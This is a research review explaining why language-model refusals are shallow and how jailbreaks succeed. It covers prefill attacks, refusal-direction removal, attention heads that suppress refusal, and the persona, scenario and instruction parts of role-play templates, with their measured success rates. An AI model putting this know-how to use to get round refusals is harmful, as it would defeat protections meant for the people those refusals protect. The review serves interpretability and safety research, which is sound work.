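A small change in the logits moves the probabilities of two tokens nearly three times as far when they are 0.5 and 0.5 as when they are 0.9 and 0.1. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for a vocabulary of any size, the norm of the softmax Jacobian, which measures this sensitivity, stays below √(2ε) whenever one token has a probability above 1 − ε.

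Training adjusts weights, not logits, so the effect of the weights on the logits also matters. If the size of that effect never exceeds some constant C, the gradient of the late probabilities with respect to the weights is at most C√(2ε). Supervised fine-tuning works on the logarithm of the target token's probability, which means dividing by that probability. Since it is above 1 − ε, the result is still small:

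late gradient per token < C√(2ε) / (1 − ε)

When a refusal follows a refusal opening, the late gradient is small because the model already predicts the target token. When a refusal follows a harmful opening, the model predicts something else, so the target's probability is low and dividing by it can make the gradient large. Training on examples that start harmfully and return to a refusal can therefore change the model's predictions at later positions, and Qi and colleagues found that it does.

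The last step extends the argument from one update to many. A small update barely changes the late tokens' probabilities, so those tokens remain predictable, with a slightly larger ε, and the next update has almost as little effect on them. Lyu and colleagues show by induction that, after K updates, the late distributions remain within a chosen tolerance of the base model's. Their proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

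Lyu and colleagues tested their assumption on two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by measuring the probability the models gave to the actual next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful replies. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions, as the theory requires, but levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. They point out that 0.5 is already high for open-ended prose, where many wordings would do equally well, and describe the result as evidence for a soft version of their assumption, "not as a literal verification" of it.

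At ε = 0.5, the proof's bound of √(2ε) equals 1, but the norm in the two-token case can never exceed 0.5, so the bound rules nothing out. For supervised fine-tuning, a more direct calculation puts the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the logits between 1 − p and √2·(1 − p), where p is the probability of the target token. Suppose the opening token of a refusal has a probability of 0.05 in the base model and the later tokens have 0.5. Each later token's gradient is then roughly half as large as the opening token's, but a refusal may contain hundreds of later tokens, so their total gradient need not be small.

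The theorem also requires a learning rate small enough that the weights move only a short distance during training, and it assumes that training succeeds at the early positions. Despite these restrictions, it gives a plausible reason for later tokens to change less than early ones, but it doesn't establish that they hardly change at all in a model like Llama-3.1-8B.

One experiment in the same paper supports the conclusion more directly. Lyu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat more supervised training on plain refusals, then prefilled its replies with harmful text. The attack success rate was 75.3% with 25 prefilled tokens and 84.3% with 100, so the model was still highly vulnerable to prefilling after the extra training. They counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so some harmless or incoherent continuations would also have counted.

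A second theory may resolve the difficulty about wording. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) proves that the gradient concentrates on the positions where the reply's harmfulness is decided and vanishes after them. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from a token only to the extent that choosing a different token would have changed the expected score. With the invented rates from the start of this section, choosing "Sure" over "I" raises the chance of harm from 0.01 to 0.60, so the first token gives a strong signal. After "I cannot", it is hard to predict whether the next word will be "help", "assist" or "provide", but the chance of harm is about 0.01 in each case, so there is almost nothing to learn about safety.

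On this view, the later tokens of a refusal only have to be equally harmless, not predictable, which is much more plausible for real text. The argument applies most naturally to training that scores whole replies for harm. Supervised fine-tuning rewards exact wording instead, so that stage still needs an explanation like Lyu and colleagues'.

Two other papers propose different causes. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the concentration to token position. In its account, early tokens depend on shorter chains of computation and get a stronger gradient, while the signal for later tokens is diluted by attention over a longer context. But if position were the whole cause, later tokens should be hard to train whatever the reply contained, and recovery examples would have little effect there. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues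 report that, in preference data, whatever distinguishes a preferred reply from a rejected one is often concentrated in the early tokens, so preference training may have less to learn from the later ones. This is compatible with either of the gradient theories, and the two effects could reinforce each other.

The depth of safety training is also only part of the explanation, because a reply can turn harmful even after a long stretch of refusal.

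### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought between the post-instruction tokens and its answer, and the answer depends on all of it. The chance of a harmful answer to prompt x becomes an average over the possible reasoning traces r:

P(harmful answer | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(harmful answer | x, r)

In a model without reasoning, whether the reply complies or refuses has to be largely determined around its first token. In a reasoning model, this could be determined before the reasoning starts, during it, or when the model switches from reasoning to the answer.

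Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for that point in four open models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They generated five reasoning traces for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, then sampled five answers from each trace. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If half of a prompt's traces always led to 0 and the other half always led to 1, the standard deviation of the scores would be 0.5 across all the prompt's answers and zero within each trace.

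Fixing the trace substantially reduced the variation on all four models. On GPT-OSS-20B the average standard deviation within a trace was 0.003, so the completed reasoning almost completely determined the answer. For prompts with mixed outcomes, the prompt alone had therefore not settled whether the model would refuse. The method can't show when the model decided on prompts that it refused every time, because an early decision and reasoning that always reached the same conclusion would both produce that result.

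The researchers then selected prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the reasoning trace. They kept the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, regenerating the rest ten times at each step. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was often fixed after one sentence. In one example, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. The same two sentences gave 1.00 and 0.13 on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and may have inherited the association from it, but Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test DeepSeek-R1 itself.

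On GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined gradually over the reasoning trace. OpenAI trained this model to reason about a written safety policy, much as Yuan and colleagues describe, while the distilled models have no documented safety training of that kind. This difference may explain the contrast, but the two models also differ in size and architecture, and the comparison covers only 32 prompts for each. Refusal in R1-Distill-Llama-8B looks similar to shallow alignment in a chat model, except that it depends on the opening of the reasoning rather than the opening of the reply.

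The refusal mass at the first answer token depends on the trace before it, so a single measurement may be misleading. If half of a template's traces left the refusal mass at 0.99 and half at 0.01, the average would be 0.50, but any single trace would give a value far from that. To measure the template's effect, it is better to sample several traces with the template and several without it, measure the refusal mass after each, and compare the averages.

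Leaving the reasoning block empty, as in Kainan and Zychlinski's measurements, can greatly change the result. When Struppek and colleagues placed prefills inside the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, all 23 types together succeeded on only 25% of requests. The model usually went on to write that the request was disallowed, and then refused. When the prefill began the final answer, with no reasoning before it, the success rate was at least 99%. This model's safety seems to depend largely on its reasoning, and without it, the model's answers depend on their opening about as much as those of older models do. The reasoning is not reliable protection either, because a prefill tailored to this model's style of reasoning succeeded on 92.2% of requests.

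In DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and most of the Qwen3 models, a successful prefill typically led to harmful content in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these outputs as successes because the harmful content was detailed and well organised, and anyone running the model can read it. A judge given only the final answer, like the one Yamaguchi and colleagues used, would score these outputs as refusals.

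A short decision written before the reply can influence it as much as an opening does. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. When they forced the decision to be a refusal, every reply was safe, even without additional training. The instruction alone raised the average share of safe replies on five multi-turn attack benchmarks from 59.9% to 66.3% on Llama and from 46.1% to 71.8% on Qwen3. The reply therefore follows the decision closely, but without additional training the model often writes the wrong decision.

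Other evidence suggests that a reasoning model can detect the harm in a request throughout its reasoning and still comply. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's hidden state at one token (the vector the model computes for that token at a given layer) to estimate the probability that the model will refuse. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples, and the researchers applied it at every position from the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

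In poorly aligned models such as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the refusal score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about where it did in well-aligned models. It then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning and open the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on the safety benchmarks, showed little or no drop.

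The closing markers are the same in every conversation, so whatever lowers the refusal score there must come from earlier text. A transformer carries information from one position to another through its attention heads. Yin and colleagues estimated each head's contribution to the score at the cliff and found a small group that lowered it. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%, which is good evidence that these heads help cause the failure.

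Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent. This seems to conflict with work by Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI, which Yamaguchi and colleagues cite as evidence that more computation at run time can make a model more robust. The models in the two studies may have learned to use their reasoning differently. Yamaguchi and colleagues also cite a study by Yong and Bach, which found that reasoning models with further training only on harmless tasks such as mathematics may write justifications for complying with harmful requests. Longer reasoning would give such a model more room for the justification.

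The high score before the cliff is harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues describe it as an intention to refuse, but they trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to ordinary conversation. These two sets differ in subject as well as outcome, so the probe may have learned to detect harmful subject matter. A finding by Yamaguchi and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this. On prompts that could go either way, the first sentence of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning often determined the outcome. If the probe were detecting the outcome, its score should already be low midway through a trace that ends in compliance. The two studies used different prompts, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a score that stays high until the last few tokens fits at least as well with a model that detected the harmful subject matter and was never going to refuse.

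## Finding where refusal is lost inside the model

Yin and colleagues' probe could not show whether a model that complies failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure what a hidden state contains, then change that state to see whether the reply changes.

### Directions and projections

A hidden state is a list of numbers, usually several thousand. Researchers often assume that a model represents a concept such as harmfulness as a direction in the space of these lists, so that moving further along the direction means more of the concept. The simplest way to estimate a direction is the difference in means. The researcher runs N harmful and M harmless requests through the model, records the hidden state h at the same layer and token position each time, and subtracts one average from the other:

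r = (1/N) Σ_i h(harmful request i) − (1/M) Σ_j h(harmless request j)

To measure a new prompt x, the researcher projects its hidden state onto the direction:

s(x) = h(x) · r / |r|

The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |r| is the length of r. A high value means the prompt is towards the harmful side. Dividing by the length of h(x) as well gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1.

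Suppose that a hidden state has only two numbers, and that it averages (4, 3) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones. Then r is (4, 3), its length is 5, and the projection is 0.8 times the first number plus 0.6 times the second. A request counts as harmful if its projection is above 2.5, halfway between the projections of the two averages. Suppose also that the rest of the model refuses whenever the first number is above 2, and that the second number reflects only the subject of the request and doesn't affect refusal.

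| Prompt | Hidden state | Projection | Reading | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmful request | (4, 3) | 5.0 | Harmful | Refusal |
| Average harmless request | (0, 0) | 0.0 | Harmless | Answer |
| Harmful request in a template | (1, 3) | 2.6 | Harmful | Answer |
| Harmless request with alarming words | (3, 0) | 2.4 | Harmless | Refusal |

Both numbers separate the average harmful request from the average harmless one, so finding which one controls the reply takes an intervention rather than more data of the same kind. Setting the second number of the harmful request to 0 lowers the projection from 5 to 3.2, and the model still refuses. Setting only the first number to 0 lowers the projection to 1.8, and the model stops refusing.

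Intervening on the whole direction is less informative. Subtracting r from the harmful average gives (0, 0) and stops the refusal, and adding r to the harmless average gives (4, 3) and causes a refusal. Both tests succeed even though the second number never affects the reply. They show that r includes something that controls refusal, but r may also include other things.

### Removing and adding the refusal direction

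In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they estimated directions at the post-instruction tokens from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then chose one using separate validation prompts.

Removing that direction from the models' hidden states nearly eliminated refusals across 100 harmful requests, and the models wrote unsafe replies. The models refused even harmless requests when the direction was added. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma-7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

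Removing the direction might stop refusals by damaging the model, so the first test needs a control. With the direction removed, the largest model in each family scored within 1.5 points of its original result on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, a benchmark on misinformation and stereotypes, which are closer to the topics that models refuse. The intervention therefore seems fairly specific to refusal.

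The direction doesn't account for every refusal, because Llama-2 models can still avoid harmful answers after it is removed. On 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, the three Llama-2 models without the direction gave harmful answers to 61–80% when there was no system message, but to only 4–23% with Llama-2's default system message. The Qwen models gave harmful answers to 75–84% with or without a system message. Llama-2's default message contains explicit safety guidelines, although further tests in the paper suggest that its wording isn't the whole explanation.

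The direction's meaning is also uncertain, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. The yoga reply fits either reading. Gemma may have treated yoga as dangerous, or the added direction may have made it open with "I am unable" and then produce a matching reason. The second is quite possible, because a reply depends strongly on its opening tokens.

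The same paper examines how one machine-optimised suffix affects the refusal direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat. The researchers ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length to control for the effect of adding text. At the last token before the reply, the hidden state stayed close to the refusal direction with the random suffix, but with the optimised suffix it was about as far from that direction as it is for harmless requests.

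They also examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the request, but when the optimised suffix was added, they shifted their attention to the suffix and contributed less. This is a plausible account of how the suffix works, but it comes from one suffix on one small model, and the researchers didn't test whether reversing the shift in attention would restore refusal.

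In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a suffix added after a request cannot change the request's hidden states. Whatever the model computed there about the harm remains intact, and the suffix can only affect how the model uses that information at later tokens. A persona template placed before the request can change the request's hidden states, so it could interfere with the detection of harm at an earlier stage.

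Earlier work by Zou and colleagues, which Arditi and colleagues cite, found that suffixes did not significantly alter a model's representation of harmfulness. This is compatible with the result on Qwen only if harmfulness and refusal are different directions.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility on three models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They first compared how often each model refused harmful instructions with and without the post-instruction tokens.

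| Model | With post-instruction tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The requests were the same in both columns, so some refusals depended on a few fixed markers that carry no information about harm. But the drop may overstate the rise in compliance, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. If nothing marks the end of the user's turn, the model might continue writing the user's message, which would count as a non-refusal.

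They then compared hidden states at two positions, the last token of the user's message and the last post-instruction token. At each position they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. The informative cases are the ones where the model got it wrong, because in those cases harmfulness and refusal come apart. For each such request, the researchers calculated which average its hidden state h was closer to:

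score = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

At the last token of the user's message, the hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it. Harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the answered harmless ones. At the last post-instruction token, the pattern reversed, and the hidden states grouped by whether the model refused. The reversal appeared in early layers of Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers of Llama-2.

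Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. On Llama-2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. For comparison, the hidden states of refused requests averaged a similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests averaged −0.14.

Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama-3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, each at its most effective layer. On Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. The link from detecting harm to refusing may be weaker in those two models, or the estimate of the harmfulness direction may be poor.

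Both directions can cause refusal, so counting refusals can't show that they do different things. The researchers therefore designed a reply-inversion test, in which judging a request harmful and refusing it call for opposite words. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't.

For a harmless request, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed Qwen2's answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not. For a harmful request, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results were similar for the other models.

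Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", which taken literally means that the model now judged them harmful. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction mainly controls surface wording, so subtracting it favours an agreeable word whatever the question. The harmfulness direction might also produce "Certainly" just by favouring agreeable words. But adding it to ordinary harmless requests makes models refuse, which a preference for agreeable words wouldn't explain. A change in the model's judgement of harm explains both effects.

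In the invented example, the difference in means mixed two quantities, but only one controlled the reply. The direction in the 13-model study may also mix two quantities, because the study's harmful requests were also the ones that models refuse. The reply-inversion test is a way to check which quantity an intervention has changed.

### How the harm signal reaches the reply

If harmfulness is present at the end of the user's message and refusal appears a few tokens later, the post-instruction tokens must be important to refusal. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that safety decisions rely too heavily on information collected at these tokens. They studied Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

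They first measured attention from the last position before the reply, comparing harmful requests with harmless ones of equal length. On harmful requests, many heads attended more to the post-instruction tokens and less to the request. For example, one head in layer 17 of Llama-3-8B shifted its attention from the noun "tea" in the request to the marker word "assistant".

Attention shows where a head takes information from, but not whether that information affects the reply. To test this, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the matching state from another. Their basic measurement was

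effect = m(harmful run with patched states) − m(harmful run)

Here m is a compliance score, the projection of the last hidden state onto the difference between harmless and harmful requests. In the harmful run, the researchers replaced the information that attention heads take from one region of the prompt with the corresponding information from a harmless run. They did this separately for the post-instruction tokens and the request.

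Patching only a few important heads at the post-instruction tokens raised the compliance score substantially. Patching the request tokens had little effect, and on most models a wide gap remained even when the researchers patched many more heads. The information about harm must originate in the request, but the experiment suggests that it reaches the last token mainly through the post-instruction tokens.

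The compliance score separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so it doesn't by itself prove that the model will comply. Leong and colleagues therefore had the patched models write full replies to HarmBench requests and used an automated detector to check for compliance. Changing the internal information at the post-instruction tokens, without changing the request, produced compliance rates similar to or higher than those of three established jailbreak methods. It worked much better than those methods on the two Llama-3 models, so their resistance to ordinary jailbreaks doesn't mean their way of refusing is more robust.

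Even adding a single space after the chat template changed refusal in several older models. The space becomes the last token before the reply, so the model predicts its first word from a token that rarely appears in that position during training.

On Llama-3-8B, Leong and colleagues also trained probes at every layer for the last few post-instruction tokens. When a jailbreak failed, the share of hidden states that the probes classified as harmful started low, then rose sharply in the middle layers to the level of ordinary harmful requests, whereas it rose only modestly when a jailbreak succeeded.

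They interpret the difference as a loss of information about harm. But they trained the probes on harmful and harmless requests at the positions where, according to Zhao and colleagues, hidden states group mainly by whether the model refuses. The probes may therefore have measured a loss of refusal while harm was still detectable at the end of the user's message. If so, both studies' results fit the same explanation, in which the harm signal is present at the request but either doesn't reach the next few tokens or doesn't turn into refusal there. Yin and colleagues found their refusal cliff at a similar place in reasoning models, on the fixed markers just before the answer.

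### Refusal and affirmation heads

If the signal is lost between the request and the reply, some attention heads should behave differently when a jailbreak succeeds. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for these heads in Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3-8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B (fine-tuned versions of Llama), using seven jailbreak methods. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) appears to be the published version, since it has the same seven authors and the same results.

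The researchers converted each head's output into logits and measured how much it favoured a refusing token over an agreeable one:

refusal score = contribution to the logit of "Sorry" − contribution to the logit of "Sure"

In Llama-2-7B, one attention head in layer 21 had by far the strongest effect towards refusal on harmful prompts, and one in layer 26 had the strongest effect towards agreement on safe prompts. He et al. call them the refusal head and the affirmation head. The Vicuna models had these heads in the same positions as the Llama-2 models of the same size.

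The table shows how active the two heads were in Llama-2-7B. Activity is scaled so that the affirmation head scores 1 on safe prompts and the refusal head scores 1 on harmful ones.

| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (layered fictional scenes) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM (request rewritten inside another task) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
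| CodeChameleon (code completion) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GPTFuzzer (automatically varied templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN (readable, machine-optimised text) | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| GCG (machine-optimised suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR (request rewritten repeatedly by another model) | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The results of He et al. suggest that a jailbreak can weaken refusal, strengthen affirmation, or do both. They conclude that all seven methods do both, but in their own figures GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength on Llama-2-7B, while AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer barely changed the affirmation head. Either change alone can alter the first token, because the odds between "Sorry" and "Sure" depend only on the difference between their logits.

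The refusal score counts only a head's direct effect on the logits, so a head in an early layer that detects harm and passes that information to a later head could score near zero. The finding that the important heads are mostly in later layers is therefore partly a result of the method. He and colleagues also didn't disable the heads to see whether refusals changed, so the names "refusal head" and "affirmation head" describe what the heads write, not whether the model depends on them. Yin and colleagues did disable heads in reasoning models, which is stronger evidence that particular heads matter.

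The researchers also report a correlation between how safe a probe rates a jailbreak prompt and how far the prompt shifts the two heads. The correlation ranges from 0.64 on Vicuna-7B to 0.79 on Llama-2-7B. However, they chose the tokens for the refusal score by finding which words best matched the probe's direction, so the two measures were likely to agree to some extent anyway.

Tracking the heads through a whole reply was more useful. In one AutoDAN example on Llama-2-7B, the reply began with a refusal. The refusal head was strongly active over the opening tokens, then weakened, and the model began to answer soon afterwards. A measurement at the last token before the reply would have shown refusal intact. For templates of this kind, a tester also has to measure the hidden states during the reply.

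Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a related competition between heads that continue the text and heads that support safety. This resembles the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues proposed, but at the level of individual components. It could also explain how a jailbreak succeeds while the refusal head stays fully active, since the continuation heads would only have to outweigh it.

### Whether the model still detects the harm

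Several studies support the view that jailbreaks stop a model from detecting harm. Ball (2026) reports evidence that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's perception of how harmful a prompt is. In *JailbreakLens*, probes on Llama-2-7B classified DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon prompts as safe at every layer. The probes classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as safe in the early layers but harmful by the last ones, although these attacks can also succeed.

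Those probes used the last token of each prompt. Zhao and colleagues object that jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts may look alike there only because the model is about to answer both. To show that the model failed to detect the harm, a researcher would have to show that the signal for harm is missing earlier, at the end of the user's message.

Zhao and colleagues measured the harmfulness score at that earlier position for successful jailbreaks. The table gives the share that still scored as harmful.

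| Type of jailbreak | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimised suffix | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Template | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

With suffixes, the harm was nearly always still detectable at the end of the user's message, but the model answered anyway. Persuasion attacks often removed this signal, most of all on Llama-2, probably because they rewrite the request itself, whereas a suffix leaves the original wording in place. Results for templates varied by model. On Qwen2, nearly half of the successful template attacks scored as harmless, so a diagnosis made on Llama-3 may be wrong for Qwen2.

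These percentages are uncertain because any score above zero counts as harmful, and Zhao and colleagues note that zero may not be the right threshold. A measure that responded to any strange or elaborate wording would also give high percentages for suffixes and templates. Placing harmless requests inside the same templates and checking that they score as harmless would rule out this explanation.

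Fine-tuning gives separate evidence that a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still detecting that they are harmful. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then accepted harmful requests outside the training set, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed.

Prefill attacks seem to be another case of this. In a small, independent study, Kwon (2026) reports that a probe still read harm at 0.91 to 0.98 while refusal collapsed. The strength of this evidence depends on the token position where the probe was applied. A prefill comes after the user's message and the post-instruction tokens, so it cannot change the hidden states at either, and a probe there would give the same reading with or without a prefill. Only a reading at the prefilled words or later could show that the signal lasts into the reply.

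*JailbreakScope* warns that a probe can also find information the model doesn't use, so an accurate probe is not evidence that the model relies on the same distinction when it refuses. The reply-inversion test is better evidence because changing the harmfulness direction changed the model's answers about harm, which shows that a model can use the signal. But that test used plain requests, so it doesn't show whether the model still uses the signal inside a jailbreak template.

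The evidence suggests that under suffix and prefill attacks, models detect that a request is harmful but don't refuse it, while under persuasion, detection itself partly fails. Templates can apparently cause either failure. The studies that separate detection from refusal used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that answer without reasoning first, so larger models and reasoning models may behave differently.

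To diagnose a particular template, a tester can measure the model's harmfulness signal at the last token of the user's message and its refusal signal at the last post-instruction token. If the template lowers only the refusal signal, the model still detects the harm, and a repair should strengthen the link between detection and refusal. If the template lowers the harmfulness signal as well, strengthening that link won't help much, and the model has to learn to detect the harm in its disguised form.

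## Testing which part of a template causes the change

The harmfulness and refusal signals show where in the model a template acts, but not which of the template's words cause the change. A persona template may contain a character, a fictional setting and a list of rules about the answer. To find out which of these matters, a tester has to change one part while keeping the rest the same.

### Adding and removing parts in every combination

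Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, did this with four role-play templates. These present a request as academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. The researchers divided each template into three parts. The persona says who is answering and what the assignment is, the scenario introduces the request as part of a situation, and the closing instructions set the task, the rules and the format of the answer. (The paper calls the last part the suffix, but it is ordinary prose, unlike a machine-optimised suffix.)

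Each of the three parts can be present or absent, which gives eight versions, from the plain request to the complete template. All eight contain the same request, and the parts that remain keep their wording and order. The researchers also wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output, and tested it in the same eight versions. Because the template's unusual text affects both requests in a pair, it can't by itself explain a difference between them.

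The researchers tested four chat models, Qwen3-14B (without reasoning), Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. In a first comparison, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of plain requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With the complete templates, average refusal rates ranged from 0% to 10.4%.

In that comparison, the plain prompts for the Llama and Qwen models included a short, generic system message, but the templated prompts had none, so the jailbreak template wasn't the only difference. Gemma's chat template doesn't accept a system message, so its prompts had none in either condition. Gemma's refusal rate on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%, which suggests that the missing system message wasn't the main cause.

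The test used the same system message for all eight versions. The table gives the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over 457 pairs of requests and all four templates. Automated judges scored the replies. The remainder are replies that were neither refusals nor harmful help.

| Parts present | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
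| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Testing each part only on its own would badly underestimate their combined effect. The persona raises the rate of harmful answers by about 4 points, the scenario by 5 and the closing instructions by 12 or 13. If these effects added up, the complete template would get harmful answers to about 36% of requests, less than half the actual figure. Removing one part at a time from the complete template is more informative. The rate stays above 50% whichever part is missing, so no single part is essential, and a filter that removed only one of them would leave most of the effect in place.

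The interaction between two parts measures how much the effect of one depends on the other. If H is the rate of harmful answers, S the scenario and U the closing instructions,

interaction = [H(S and U) − H(U)] − [H(S) − H(none)]

From the table, this is (65.8 − 26.4) − (19.3 − 13.9), or 34 points, and 35.0 points when Qwen3-14B is included. Across all four models, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raises harmful answers by 38.4 points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raises them by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raises harmful answers by another 12.4 points.

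When the persona is present, the interaction between the scenario and the closing instructions is −9.2 points, so each seems to weaken the other's effect. This may be largely a ceiling effect, because a rate cannot go above 100%. On the log-odds scale, which has no ceiling, independent effects would give 83% for the complete template in the three-model table, close to the observed 80%. Without the persona, the same calculation gives 35% for the scenario and closing instructions together, but the observed rate is 66%, so their interaction in that case is more than an artefact of the scale.

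The judges marked 9,302 of 58,496 replies as uncertain, which limits how confident we can be in the interactions. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated what would happen if every uncertain or unclassified label were wrong in the least favourable way. The 38.4- and 53.7-point effects would shrink to 9.9 and 17.9 points, while the 35-point interaction could disappear or reverse. None of the eight versions replaces a missing part with neutral text of the same length, so some of each effect could also come from the extra length.

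The table also shows why a tester should score harmful answers separately from refusals. The model refuses at almost the same rate, about 24%, whether the template combines a persona with a scenario or a scenario with closing instructions, but the second combination gets harmful answers 15 percentage points more often. Closing instructions that specify the task may help turn a non-refusal into a detailed reply.

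### What remains of the harm signal

To see what the templates change inside the model, the researchers compared hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. Let r be the average hidden state for plain harmful requests minus the average for their plain harmless counterparts, and let d be the same difference when both are inside the template. The retention score is

retention = (d · r) / |r|²

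The score is 1 if the difference is as strong along its original direction as it was without the template, and 0 if nothing remains along that direction. The paper calls the score harmfulness retention when it is computed on the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer when it is computed on the post-instruction tokens.

The table gives the range across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 of values averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. It includes only requests that the model refused in plain form.

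| Requests | Harmfulness retention | Refusal transfer |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, template removed the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, model still refused | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, template removed the refusal | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench, model still refused | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

When a template succeeds, most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests is still present at the request, but little of it remains just before the reply. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that many jailbreaks leave the harm detectable. Including harmless counterparts makes the evidence better controlled.

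A score can be low because the difference shrank or because its direction changed. On Llama with AdvBench, the difference at the request kept 99% of its length and had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with its original direction. At the post-instruction tokens, it kept only 29% of its length and had a cosine similarity of 0.47, so both changes lowered the score there.

Some of the difference between the two positions is expected, because the closing instructions come after the request and can affect only later hidden states. It is therefore more useful to compare requests the model answered with those it still refused. Refusal transfer was lower for the answered requests in all three models, and it remained lower when the researchers used one shared reference direction and excluded templates with very few refusals. Qwen3-14B could not be compared this way because it no longer refused any requests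 under any of the templates.

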